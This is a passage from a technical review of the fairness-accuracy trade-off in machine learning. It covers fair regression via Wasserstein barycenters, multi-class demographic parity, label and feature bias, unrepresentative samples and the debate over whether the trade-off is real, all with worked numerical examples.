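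In return, the regulator gets a guarantee about every possible use of the data. Suppose the groups are equally large and the altered records leave half the applicants with a group probability of 0.45 and half with 0.55. The most unfair policy is to accept everyone in one half and nobody in the other, which accepts 55% of one group and 45% of the other. No bank can therefore create a gap of more than 10 points, even on purpose.

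A guarantee about the ratio of selection rates is harder to give than one about the gap, because it depends on the most revealing record rather than on how much the records reveal on average. In this example the worst ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, which just passes the four-fifths rule. But if one applicant in a thousand still had a group probability of 0.9, a hostile bank could accept only those applicants, and the ratio would be 0.11.

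The bureau may not know who repaid, because banks often don't share that information. McNamara and colleagues prove that the bureau can still limit the cost of mistrust by changing the records as little as possible, provided the target and group probabilities vary smoothly with the features. Smaller changes also make it less likely that two similar people end up with very different records. In their tests on census and Broward County data, heavier cleaning reduced the largest gap a hostile user could create but also distorted the records more.

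### Attributes with many values

Menon and Williamson's 2018 analysis allows only two groups. For an attribute like age, a lender has to pick a cutoff, as they did at 25 for the German credit records, and differences within each group then go unnoticed. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) proposed a definition of fairness that also works for attributes with many categories or a continuous scale.

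They compare the average loss in each group, where the loss can be any measure of how bad the predictions are, and ask that these averages be similar. To express this in a single number, they borrow from finance, which has measures that summarise a range of possible losses. One such measure is the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst cases only. In this setting, as *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) explains, it is the worst average loss among subgroups of a given size.

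For example, suppose a lender has customers in ten equally large age bands, with error rates rising from 11% to 20% in steps of one percentage point. The overall error rate is 15.5%, and the average over the worst fifth of customers is 19.5%. A lender that minimises the average over the worst fifth will accept more mistakes in the eight better-served bands if this reduces errors in the other two. The objective moves closer to the overall error rate as the share of customers it covers grows, and closer to the error rate in the worst band as that share shrinks.

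Williamson and Menon show that the resulting objective is convex, which avoids poor local minima. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) extends the approach to many outcomes and many groups. It uses risk measures first for each component of the error and then to combine the components.

Requiring similar losses across groups is different from requiring equal selection rates. A perfect predictor has no loss in any group, so it meets the first requirement however much the base rates differ. Like equal opportunity, the similar-loss requirement therefore does not support the claim that accuracy and fairness can both be maximal only under independence.

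### Parity for numerical predictions

Many systems predict a number, such as a salary or a credit score, and leave the decision to someone else. Demographic parity then requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups. If 30% of the predictions for group 0 are above 60, then 30% of those for group 1 must be too, and the same must hold for every other threshold.

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently derive how much this increases squared error. Both let the predictor use the protected attribute.

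Without a constraint, the best prediction is the average outcome among people with the same features and group. For any other prediction,

mean squared error = unavoidable error + average of (prediction − best prediction)²

The unavoidable error is the same for every predictor, so the cost of fairness is the last term alone. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) also separates the error this way. The problem is therefore to change the best predictions as little as possible so that they have the same distribution in both groups.

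Mathematicians measure this kind of change with the Wasserstein distance. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions of predictions is the smallest average squared change that turns one into the other. The average is always smallest when the predictions stay in order. Suppose the predictions 1 and 2 must become 3 and 4. Moving 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 gives squared changes that total 4 + 4 = 8, while moving 1 to 4 and 2 to 3 gives 9 + 1 = 10.

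Both teams proved that the cost of demographic parity is

the smallest possible value of p₀ × W²(group 0, common) + p₁ × W²(group 1, common)

where W² is the squared Wasserstein distance between a group's best predictions and a common distribution, and the minimum is over all common distributions. The theorem assumes that predictions vary continuously within each group. Le Gouic and colleagues show that without this assumption the formula is still a lower bound. They also extend it to any fairness requirement that depends only on how predictions are distributed in each group, such as a limit on how far the groups' averages may differ.

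The best fair prediction is an average of the predicted salaries at the same percentile in each group, weighted by the sizes of the groups. For example, a person at the 70th percentile in group 0 and a person at the 70th percentile in group 1 both get the weighted average of their two predicted salaries. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group.

Chzhen and colleagues calculate how much more an employer would pay such a matched pair. If 80% of workers are in a group that earns 60 and 20% are in a group that earns 50, equalizing pay gives everyone 58. A pair with one worker from each group then costs 116 instead of 110. The total wage bill stays the same, because the employer has four workers from the larger group for every one from the smaller, and those five workers together earn 290 both before and after the change.

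### The cost for two groups

With two groups, the cost depends only on the differences between people of equal rank. Let d be the difference between the two groups' predictions at some percentile, and let group 0 have a share p of the population. The weighted average is at a distance of (1 − p)d from group 0's prediction and pd from group 1's, so the average squared change is

p × (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) × p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

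The cost of parity is p(1 − p) times the average of d² over all percentiles.

If the predictions are normally distributed in each group, with means m₀ and m₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, a person z standard deviations above their group's mean has a counterpart at the same z in the other group. The difference between them is (m₁ − m₀) + (σ₁ − σ₀)z. Since z has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula becomes

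cost = p(1 − p) × [(m₁ − m₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²]

Suppose two groups are equally large, their mean predictions are 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and the spreads are equal. Independence then raises the mean squared error by 0.25 × 100, or 25, because every prediction in group 0 rises by 5, every prediction in group 1 falls by 5, and 5² is 25. If the mean squared error was 100 before, it is now 125, and the typical miss grows from 10 to about 11.2. If one group is a tenth of the population, the increase in mean squared error is only 9.

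A difference in spread can have the same cost. If both groups have a mean prediction of 55 but their standard deviations are 5 and 15, the cost is also 25. Parity then requires the lender to exaggerate the differences between people in the first group and understate them in the second.

The same reasoning applies to three or more groups. If predictions are normally distributed within each group, the cost is the variance of the groups' means plus the variance of their standard deviations, with each group weighted by its size. For example, three groups of equal size with means of 50, 55 and 60 and the same standard deviation have a cost of about 16.7.

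The first reductions in unfairness add little error, as with yes-or-no decisions. Halving the gap between means of 50 and 60 requires moving each prediction by 2.5, which adds 6.25 to the mean squared error, a quarter of what closing the gap would add. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) sets the requirement as a fraction of the unfairness of the best unconstrained predictor. A regulator can then ask for a given improvement without knowing in advance how unfair that predictor is.

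### Independence of the predictions

For numerical predictions, the error that demographic parity adds is an average of squared distances, so it is zero only if no prediction has to change. This happens exactly when the best predictions are already independent of the protected attribute, which is a different condition from the target being independent of it.

Parity can have a cost even when the target is independent of the group. Suppose outcomes in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, but the features are much more informative about group 0. The best predictions have a standard deviation of 12 in group 0 and 4 in group 1, because a lender that knows little about people should predict close to the average for everyone. If the groups are the same size, the cost of parity is 0.25 × 8², or 16.

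The target can also depend on the group even when parity adds no error. Suppose the best predictions have the same distribution in both groups, but outcomes in group 1 are more widely scattered around them. The outcomes then have different distributions, although the best predictions already satisfy parity. When the features completely determine the target, the best prediction is the target itself, so parity adds no error exactly when the target is independent of the group.

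Parity can make a score less accurate without making the decisions based on it worse. In the dependent case, the lender loses nothing by satisfying parity. But a credit bureau that publishes the target probabilities needs equal selection rates at every threshold, as does a lender whose threshold may change. The bureau therefore has to change 0.9 for the better half of group 0 and 0.7 for the better half of group 1 to 0.8, which raises the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.125.

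Le Gouic and colleagues warn that their formula doesn't give the cost of fairness for classifiers. A classifier's squared error equals its error rate, since each mistake counts as 1, but the formula compares it with the squared error of the best probability estimate instead of the error rate of the best classifier. If 80% of the applicants with certain features repay, predicting 0.8 for all of them gives a mean squared error of 0.16, while the best yes-or-no decision is wrong 20% of the time. The formula would count the difference of 0.04 as a cost of fairness, although it comes from having to say yes or no.

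### Other measures of error

Squared error is unsuitable for some purposes, for example because a few extreme outcomes can dominate it. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, extended the result to a wide class of error measures. Under mild conditions, the best fair predictor for any of these measures finds a person's percentile within their own group, then converts it into a prediction using a function shared by all groups. Only this function depends on the error measure.

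For cross-entropy, a standard measure for predicted probabilities, the best function is again the weighted average of the two groups' predictions. A credit bureau that publishes probabilities should therefore make the same adjustment under either measure. For predicted counts, such as the number of daily activities an elderly person needs help with, the best function under the standard Poisson model averages the expected counts.

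Under absolute error, which counts a miss of 2 as 2 instead of 4, the best prediction at each percentile is instead the median outcome of both groups' members, pooled in proportion to group size. Feng and colleagues note that this median generally has no closed formula. If there is very little noise and one group is larger, the median is close to the larger group's own prediction, so almost all of the adjustment falls on the smaller group, as it does for a classifier with a perfectly predictable target. Under squared error, both groups' predictions move, although the smaller group's move further.

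Feng and colleagues also simulated data in which belonging to one group raises the outcome by 1 or by 5. They measured error with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, and parity increased the error clearly more when the shift was 5. The groups are equally likely and otherwise have the same features, so under squared error parity would add 0.25 × 1² = 0.25 for the smaller shift and 0.25 × 5² = 6.25 for the larger one. The unavoidable mean squared error is about 94, so even the larger increase is only about 7%.

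Other recent work also uses squared error. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, proved that under fairly general conditions, no fair method learns substantially faster from data than training the best ordinary predictor possible and adjusting its outputs afterwards. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) averages the groups' predictions separately at each value of a further variable, so the groups need the same distribution of predictions only among people who share that value.

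### Many outcomes and many groups

Classifiers often have to choose among more than two outcomes. A recruitment site might sort people into occupations, and demographic parity then requires the share of people assigned to any given occupation to be the same in every group. Xian and colleagues found the lowest error possible under this constraint for any number of outcomes and groups, including when the features leave the outcome uncertain.

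Suppose a person's features imply a 70% chance of being a nurse, a 20% chance of being a doctor and a 10% chance of being a lawyer. These three probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one occupation. Classifying the person as a nurse moves the point to the nurse corner. Half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.3, which is the chance that the classification is wrong.

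The lowest error under parity is therefore the solution to another transport problem. The classifier has to move every group's points to the corners so that the share arriving at any given corner is the same for every group. It also has to minimize the average distance moved, which is the total error. The cost of fairness is this minimum minus the error of the best unconstrained classifier, which moves every point to its nearest corner.

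The best fair classifier generalises the separate thresholds. Each group has a bonus, positive or negative, for each occupation, and the classifier picks the occupation for which the probability plus the bonus is highest. If someone has a 45% chance of being a nurse and a 40% chance of being a doctor, a bonus of 0.1 for doctors in their group changes the classification from nurse to doctor. This raises the chance of a mistake from 55% to 60%, an increase equal to the difference between the two probabilities. With only two outcomes, the bonuses reduce to one threshold per group. As with thresholds, the classifier may have to break ties at random.

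If the features determine everyone's occupation and two groups are equally large, the accuracy lost by giving both groups the same predicted shares depends only on the share of each occupation in each group. For example, one group might be 50% nurses, 30% doctors and 20% lawyers, and the other 30%, 30% and 40%. To equalize the predicted shares, the classifier has to misclassify 20% of one group or split the same number of errors between the two groups. Either way, overall accuracy falls by 10 percentage points.

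When a yes-or-no target is perfectly predictable, the best common selection rate for several groups is the median of their base rates, weighted by group size. For three equally sized groups with base rates of 70%, 50% and 40%, that rate is 50%. The classifier then misclassifies 20% of the first group, none of the second and 10% of the third, so the cost is again 10 points. For two groups, the weighted median is the base rate of the larger one, which gives the earlier formula.

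Xian and colleagues also used the result to build an algorithm that adjusts the output of an existing model. The algorithm needs estimates of each person's probability of each outcome. They proved that errors in these estimates raise the error rate by no more than the total error in a person's probabilities, averaged over people. They tested the algorithm on American census data with five racial groups and five income bands, and on a task of predicting people's occupations from their biographies. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the only earlier method they knew of that adjusts outputs for many groups and outcomes. Some disparity remained, especially in the tasks with more groups and outcomes, and they suspect the main reason was too little data.

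## 2019 to 2026: accuracy measured against biased data

All the costs in the previous sections are measured by comparing a classifier's decisions with the recorded target. If the records are wrong, a fairness constraint can make a classifier look less accurate while improving its decisions. Kamiran and Calders noticed this problem in 2011, and from 2019 researchers tried to work out how much of the cost comes from errors in the records.

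### A constraint that corrects the records

Suppose an employer wants to hire people who would do a job well, and its only evidence is managers' ratings of past staff. Applicants fall into two equally large groups, 0 and 1, and half of each group is truly qualified. The ratings are right for everyone except the graduates of one college, who make up a tenth of group 1. All of these graduates are qualified, but managers record their success as failure 60% of the time. The recorded target probability η is therefore 0.4 for the graduates, 1 for other qualified people and 0 for unqualified people.

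The most accurate classifier for the recorded labels accepts everyone with η above 0.5, which means 50% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. It rejects all the graduates, who make up 5% of all applicants. Only 40% of the graduates have a recorded success, so the recorded error is 2% of all applicants and recorded accuracy is 98%. In fact, rejecting any graduate is a mistake, so true accuracy is 95%.

Under demographic parity, the employer has to close a gap of 10 percentage points. Refusing a qualified member of group 0 loses one correct decision, while accepting a graduate loses only 0.2 of one on average by the recorded labels. The employer therefore accepts all the graduates. Recorded accuracy falls to 97%, and true accuracy rises to 100%.

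This works only because the graduates still have a higher rate of recorded success than unqualified people. If managers never recorded a graduate's success, η would be 0 for both graduates and unqualified people, and the employer would have no reason to prefer the graduates. It could accept 10% of group 1, chosen from a pool that makes up 60% of the group and is only one-sixth graduates, or it could refuse 10% of group 0. These options would be equally bad by the recorded labels. Choosing at random from the pool would lower true accuracy to about 92%, and refusing people from group 0 would lower it to 90%.

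| Graduates' successes | Constraint | Recorded accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded 40% of the time | None | 98% | 95% |
| Recorded 40% of the time | Demographic parity | 97% | 100% |
| Never recorded | None | 100% | 95% |
| Never recorded | Demographic parity | 95% | 90% to 100%, depending on whom the employer picks |

Equal opportunity also leads the employer to hire the graduates if managers record some of the graduates' successes. The classifier accepts all the recorded successes in group 0 but only 40 of every 44 in group 1, and hiring the graduates closes that gap with the least loss of accuracy on the recorded data. If managers never record a graduate's success, the classifier already accepts every recorded success in both groups, so equal opportunity has no effect and the employer still doesn't hire the graduates.

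An employer can't tell from the ratings alone whether a constraint will help. The ratings in the first two rows would be the same if managers were always right and only 40% of the graduates were qualified. Parity would then lower true accuracy from 98% to 97%. To know which case it is in, the employer needs other evidence, such as an audit of the ratings.

### Simulated label bias

Real datasets rarely contain both recorded and true labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan used simulations in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They generated one set of data in which the features and true labels were independent of the protected attribute, then corrupted the labels in a way that depended on the attribute. For another set, they took the COMPAS records from Broward County, treated recorded reoffending as the true label, and added errors to it. The groups in these records have different base rates, so they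 also made a version that left out some people to equalise the rates.

Wick and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with three fair ones, all trained on the corrupted labels. The first fair classifier used the reweighing method of Kamiran and Calders. The second penalised differences between the groups' average predictions on the training data, and the third applied the same penalty to a large set of unlabelled examples. They repeated each test ten times and measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

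On the version of COMPAS with equal base rates and 25% label bias, fairer classifiers scored worse against the corrupted labels and better against the true ones. The differences were modest, since the scores on Wick and colleagues' conference poster are all between roughly 0.58 and 0.65. The advantage of the fair classifiers grew as the labels became more biased.

When Wick and colleagues left the different base rates in place, fairness lowered accuracy at low levels of label bias, even measured against the true labels. It raised accuracy only when label bias was large enough.

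They also tested the classifiers on training data that was missing people with positive labels from the protected group. An ordinary classifier then treated that group unfairly, while two of the fair classifiers overcompensated in its favour. These two equalised selection rates in a sample that lacked the group's best candidates, which meant higher selection rates for the group in the real population. The classifier with the penalty on unlabelled people avoided this because nobody was missing from the unlabelled set.

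Wick and colleagues admit that their argument comes close to begging the question, because it assumes that the truth is fair and then finds that fairness improves accuracy. They reply that the result does not follow automatically, since a coin toss is also fair without being accurate. That is true, but the result still depends mostly on the assumption. They call this assumption "we're all equal", a term from Sorelle Friedler and colleagues. They consider it reasonable for many targets, such as whether someone is qualified for a job. They add that earlier results on the trade-off are sound, and that whoever uses a classifier must judge which assumptions apply.

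According to the meta-review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS found the paper's technical contribution and experiments weak but accepted it for its ideas.

### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a result of this kind. In their model, the best classifier accepts the same share of each group. In both groups, it is wrong about a share e of the people it accepts and the same share of those it refuses. The two groups therefore have equal base rates.

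The data on group 0 are accurate. In group 1, which is a share r of the population, only a share k₊ of the people with positive targets and a share k₋ of those with negative targets get into the data. A share m of the remaining positives then receive a negative label. Blum and Stangl ask which classifier has the lowest error on these data, given unlimited records, if it must also satisfy equal opportunity on them. It is the truly best classifier whenever

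(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₊ − e·k₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e(1 − 2m)k₊] > 0

On the biased data, refusing everybody looks better if the first inequality fails, and accepting everybody looks better if the second fails. Both inequalities hold when group 1 is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, however bad the records are, as long as some successes remain.

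Suppose group 1 is a quarter of the population, half of each group would repay a loan, and the best classifier accepts half of each group and is right 90% of the time. The lender's records wrongly list 60% of the good borrowers in group 1 as defaulters. Of the people in group 1 whom the best classifier accepts, 90% would repay, but the records show only 36% repaying, so an unconstrained lender refuses the whole group. Its accuracy is 87.5% when measured against the records and 80% when measured against true outcomes. Under equal opportunity, its accuracy against the records falls to 84%, but its true accuracy rises to 90%.

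Equal opportunity works here for two reasons. First, the errors in the records affect good borrowers at random, whether or not the best classifier would accept them, so the best classifier still accepts 90% of the recorded good borrowers in each group and satisfies the constraint. Second, under the constraint, a lender that wants to refuse everyone in group 1 must also refuse everyone in group 0, where the records are correct and refusing good borrowers would clearly count as a mistake.

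Equalised odds also succeeds if good borrowers are missing from the data, but it fails if they are mislabelled. The best classifier accepts many of the mislabelled borrowers in group 1, and they count as false positives, so its false positive rate looks higher for that group.

Demographic parity fails if good borrowers are missing from the data. Suppose prediction is perfect, half of each group would repay, and half of the good borrowers in group 1 are missing. Only a third of the remaining members of group 1 would repay, so a lender that wants equal selection rates in the data has to accept bad borrowers from group 1 or refuse good ones from group 0. This is the overcompensation that Wick and colleagues observed.

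Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong, but this doesn't follow from their model. Wrong labels don't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group. If nobody is missing from the data, parity recovers that classifier under the same inequalities as equal opportunity, as it did in the graduates example.

A lender could also reweight the data, giving recorded successes in group 1 more weight until they are as common as in group 0. This corrects for wrong labels or missing records alone, but it can fail when both occur. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay, but the records show half of group 1's good borrowers as defaulters and omit two-thirds of its true defaulters. Of 120 people in group 1, 15 recorded successes and 45 recorded failures remain. The recorded success rate is still a quarter, the same as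 in group 0, so reweighting changes nothing and does not correct for the mislabeled borrowers.

| Method | Successes missing | Successes mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |

("Works" for the three constraints means that the method recovers the best classifier if the inequalities hold.)

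All of this assumes that the classifier that is best on accurate data is already fair. A lender with accurate data could then satisfy any of the three constraints without losing accuracy, and the theorem shows how it can find the same classifier with inaccurate data. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to crimes for which groups have similar offending rates but very different arrest rates. Mohit Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, drops the assumption that mistakes are spread evenly. The result then covers any population whose best classifier is robust and, as before, fair, if the amount of bias meets similar conditions.

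### Features that say less about one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct and the features are biased. For example, an exam might measure ability less well in one group because its members had less practice with such exams, which makes qualified and unqualified people in that group harder to tell apart.

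They measure this with Chernoff information, a quantity from information theory. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among people with negative and positive targets, it is

C(P₀, P₁) = −log of the smallest value of Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) · P₁(x)^u for u between 0 and 1

If the two distributions are identical, the sum is always 1 and C is zero. If they barely overlap, the sum can be close to zero and C is large. The error rate of the best classifier is at most e^(−C), which falls as C rises. Dutta and colleagues use C because the exact error rate is often hard to calculate.

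In their example, exam scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the privileged group, unqualified people score 0 on average and qualified people 4. In the other group, the averages are 1 and 4. For two such distributions, C is the squared distance between the averages divided by 8, which gives 2 for the privileged group and 1.125 for the other.

The best pass mark is halfway between the averages, so it is 2 in the privileged group and 2.5 in the other. (Dutta and colleagues mistakenly give the second as 1.5.) The classifier then turns away 2.3% of qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second pass mark to 2 makes both rates 2.3%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it lets in 15.9% of the unqualified people in that group, and accuracy for that group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

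Their first theorem generalises this. If C differs between the groups, the best classifiers treat the groups unequally, and any classifier that treats them equally is worse for at least one of them. (Equal treatment here means equal bounds on the rates at which qualified people lose out, so the rates themselves may still differ.) In their main setting half of each group is qualified, so the target is independent of the protected attribute, but fairness still has a cost.

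Their second theorem is that "ideal" distributions always exist for the disadvantaged group, under which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, they move the average score of the group's unqualified people from 1 to 0. The group's scores then have the same distribution as the privileged group's, and a pass mark of 2 is best for both.

This proves less than it may seem to, because almost any rule is optimal for some invented population. Hiring people with even house numbers, for example, is optimal if exactly those people are qualified. Dutta and colleagues also require their ideal group to be as easy to classify as the privileged one, but they acknowledge that many distributions meet this requirement, and they suggest choosing one close to the real data. The proof doesn't show that the chosen distribution describes the applicants' true abilities. In this setting the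 labels are correct, so the employer hires 15.9% of the unqualified people in that group, however accurate the rule is on an ideal dataset.

Their third theorem is more useful in practice. Collecting another feature raises C exactly when it adds information about the target that the existing features lack. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second exam, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The fair classifier's accuracy in that group rises from 90.9% to 92.7%, and the cost of fairness there falls from about 2.4 points to 1.6. Collecting the extra feature improves decisions about real people, but it can burden those who have to supply the information. Dutta and colleagues reply that an employer can collect it from everyone.

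### A world in which the attribute has no effect

Leininger and colleagues look at unfairness that can exist even when the labels and features are accurate. For example, past discrimination may have left one group poorer, so its members default more often. Many people would still say that a lender shouldn't hold this difference against them.

Leininger and colleagues therefore measure accuracy in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, an idea from earlier work by Ludwig Bothmann and others. In this world, the protected attribute has no causal effect on the target, either directly or through other features such as income or debt. The argument starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should receive equal treatment. If people who differ only in their group count as equals, then differences caused by their group shouldn't affect the decision.

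In this world demographic parity, equalised odds and equal accuracy of positive predictions all hold, and none of them reduces accuracy. By definition, the attribute influences neither the features nor the target, so the two groups have the same distribution of both. This is a stronger condition than equal base rates, which alone don't ensure that parity can be achieved without losing accuracy. Any classifier that uses only these features, including the most accurate one, therefore treats the groups alike.

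To test the idea, they simulated loan applications in 25 runs of 10,000 people. Each run had a realistic version, in which group membership affected the loan amount, existing debt and repayment, and a fictitious version without these effects. They trained eleven classifiers on the realistic data with increasing penalties for unequal average predictions between groups. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random person with a positive target gets a higher score than a random person with a negative one. As fairness increased, AUC fell on the realistic test data but rose on the fictitious test data.

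A real lender has no data from the fictitious world, so Leininger and colleagues tried two existing methods that approximate it, fairadapt and warping. Both replace each disadvantaged person's values with those at the same percentile of the other group. For example, they replace a loan amount at the 30th percentile of the person's own group with the amount at the 30th percentile of the other. Both methods also change the target.

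They then applied the methods to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. The target was whether the lender approved the loan. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants, who made up only 5.2% of all applicants. The table shows results for ordinary classifiers, each trained and tested on the same kind of data.

| Data | Gap in selection rates | Gap in false positive rates | AUC |
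|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, realistic | 17.5 points | 21.8 points | 0.887 |
| Simulation, fictitious | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 1.8 points | 2.8 points | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 0.893 |
| Wisconsin, original | 19.1 points | 16.0 points | 0.716 |
| Wisconsin, fairadapt | 1.1 points | 0.9 points | 0.712 |
| Wisconsin, warping | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.713 |

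The gaps nearly disappeared and AUC barely changed. Leininger and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original Wisconsin data with fairness penalties of different strengths. Classifiers with stronger penalties had a lower AUC on the original data but a higher AUC on the altered data.

But in the altered data, the approval rate for Black applicants is about 68%, almost exactly the white rate. The methods must have turned at least 800 refusals into approvals among some 4,400 Black applicants. A classifier that predicts similar approval rates for both groups naturally fits such labels better. The experiment shows that the methods make the groups alike, as intended, but not that fairer decisions would have been more accurate about who deserved a loan or would have repaid it, because nobody knows this for the refused applicants. Changing a random set of refusals into approvals would probably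 have passed the same test.

Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every dependence between group and target as unjust, and that the methods need a correct account of what causes what. They justify equal base rates by assuming that the real differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Even then, the two causes affect a lender differently. If biased data collection has hidden good borrowers, parity can help the lender find them. But if past discrimination has made people poorer, some who would have repaid in a fairer world will default, and the lender or someone else will bear the loss.

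### Unrepresentative samples

Data can also mislead when every record is right but the groups appear in the wrong proportions. A hospital might train a model on patients of whom 10% belong to a minority, then use it in a region where the minority is 30% of the population. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, show how this distorts estimates of the cost of fairness. Call a classifier's shortfall the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error in the population where it will be used, under the same constraint. Then

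fair classifier's error − ordinary classifier's error = price of fairness + fair classifier's shortfall − ordinary classifier's shortfall

The price of fairness, which earlier sections call the cost, is never negative. But an ordinary classifier trained on the wrong mixture can have a large shortfall. If the fairness constraint happens to give the minority more influence on training, the fair classifier can have a smaller shortfall, and fairness then appears to raise accuracy.

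One remedy is to reweight the groups to their true proportions before making any comparison, but this can overcorrect in a small sample. If 50 of 1,000 training records are women and women make up half the population, each woman needs 19 times the weight of each man, and a few unusual women could distort the classifier. Asiaee and Aryan prove a bound on the error that is lowest when the groups are weighted between their sample proportions and their true ones. In a simulation where a minority group made up 10% of the sample and 50% of the population, the best weight for that group was about 30%.

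On census income records with those 50 women, the ordinary classifier was right 74.8% of the time and one with a penalty for demographic disparity 76.2%, so fairness seemed to add 1.4 points. But a reweighted ordinary classifier reached 77.5%, 1.3 points more than the one with the penalty. These figures need some caution because in another of their experiments on the same records, the ordinary classifier was right 82.3% of the time even though women were only 1% of 1,000 training records. It is hard to see why a less extreme imbalance should give a much lower accuracy.

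Their main tests, with 20 runs each, show a smaller effect. When women were 10% of the training data, reweighting raised accuracy on the census records from 82.8% to 83.1%. Adding the fairness penalty then lowered it to 78.5%, so the wrong proportions explained little of the loss from fairness. Asiaee and Aryan call this 4.6-point drop the true price of demographic parity, but it also includes any accuracy lost because their fair classifier was not the best possible one, so the loss due to parity itself could be smaller. On the COMPAS records, reweighting raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8%.

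### The dispute over what the cost means

These results contributed to a wider debate about whether the trade-off is real. A. Feder Cooper and Ellen Abrams argued in 2021 that researchers studying the trade-off treat accuracy as neutral, although it depends on labels shaped by history. In their view, framing fairness and accuracy as opposed rules out in advance "the very reasonable possibility that accuracy is generally in accord with fairness".

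*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a draft by a law professor at Oxford, makes a related argument about the choice of target. An employer wants good employees, but no dataset has a column for that, so a hiring model might instead predict how similar an applicant is to current staff. A fairness constraint that makes the model worse at predicting similarity can make it better at finding good employees. Cofone concludes that there is no general trade-off, only a choice about which measure of accuracy to use and whose interests it serves.

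Cofone is right that there is no universal trade-off. Menon and Williamson's analysis implies this too, since the cost of fairness is zero in some populations. Cofone's argument about targets is also sound, and it applies even if every label is accurate. But once an employer has chosen a target, the cost of fairness for that target is a definite number, and it may be large even if nobody disputes the target.

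He also argues that criteria such as equalised odds can't conflict with accuracy because they are about accuracy. This is a mistake, because equalising error rates can mean making worse decisions about one group, as in Hardt and colleagues' credit example.

Poe and El Mestari (2023) argue the opposite in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*. They hold that the trade-off is an external constraint that exists wherever groups differ, and that researchers can't remove it by describing the problem differently. Choosing another target, in their view, would only produce a different gap. They also object to calling an accurate figure "biased" because it differs between groups, since this presents a moral judgement as a statistical one. This objection has some force against Leininger and colleagues' fictitious world, although Leininger and colleagues state their moral assumptions openly.

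Poe and El Mestari rely on the reading that accuracy and fairness can both be maximal only under independence. That reading is false in general. They also claim that the two can agree only where no fairness intervention is needed. The employer with the qualified graduates is a counterexample. The groups are equally qualified, but the records and the employer's decisions differ between them, and parity corrects both. Poe and El Mestari would answer that inaccurate outcomes call for a more representative sample or a better model. But a larger sample of the same managers' ratings would contain the same errors, and a model that predicted those ratings better would still turn the graduates away.

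They add that machine learning is least useful where the gaps between groups are largest, because a simple quota could do the same job. This is true only in the extreme case. Otherwise, the lender still needs predictions to decide whom to accept, because a quota sets only the number accepted from each group. With base rates of 70% and 50% and perfect prediction, for example, a classifier under exact parity is right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for accepting everybody.

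Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "biased" for several different problems. Mislabelled successes, uninformative features, skewed samples and unjust histories can all make data biased, but only in some of these cases would a fairer classifier make fewer mistakes about real people. Menon and Williamson mostly avoid this dispute. They describe unfairness as a property of the data and say that they do not derive the right trade-off. A lender can use their analysis to find how much recorded accuracy it would lose at each level of fairness, but not to decide how far to trust the records or how much accuracy to give up.

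### Demographic parity when base rates truly differ

The moral question is hardest when the records are accurate and the groups really differ, because parity then leads to wrong decisions about real people.

One argument for doing so is that the difference may itself result from injustice. If a group is poorer because lenders, employers or governments mistreated it, then deciding purely by expected repayment disadvantages its members again. Loans and jobs also affect what people can do later, so equal access now may narrow the difference in the next generation. Leininger and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that treating people fairly can require compensating for such inequalities. Someone who holds this view can accept that parity causes more mistakes and still argue that society should bear the consequences.

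The main argument against parity is that it treats individuals with the same prospects differently. A good borrower from group 0 may lose a loan to someone less likely to repay, although neither caused the difference between the groups. Lending to people who will default can also hurt them, since they may lose their savings or home. In pretrial detention, the harm can fall on future victims of crime. Equal selection rates also leave the causes of the difference in place, such as worse schools for one group.

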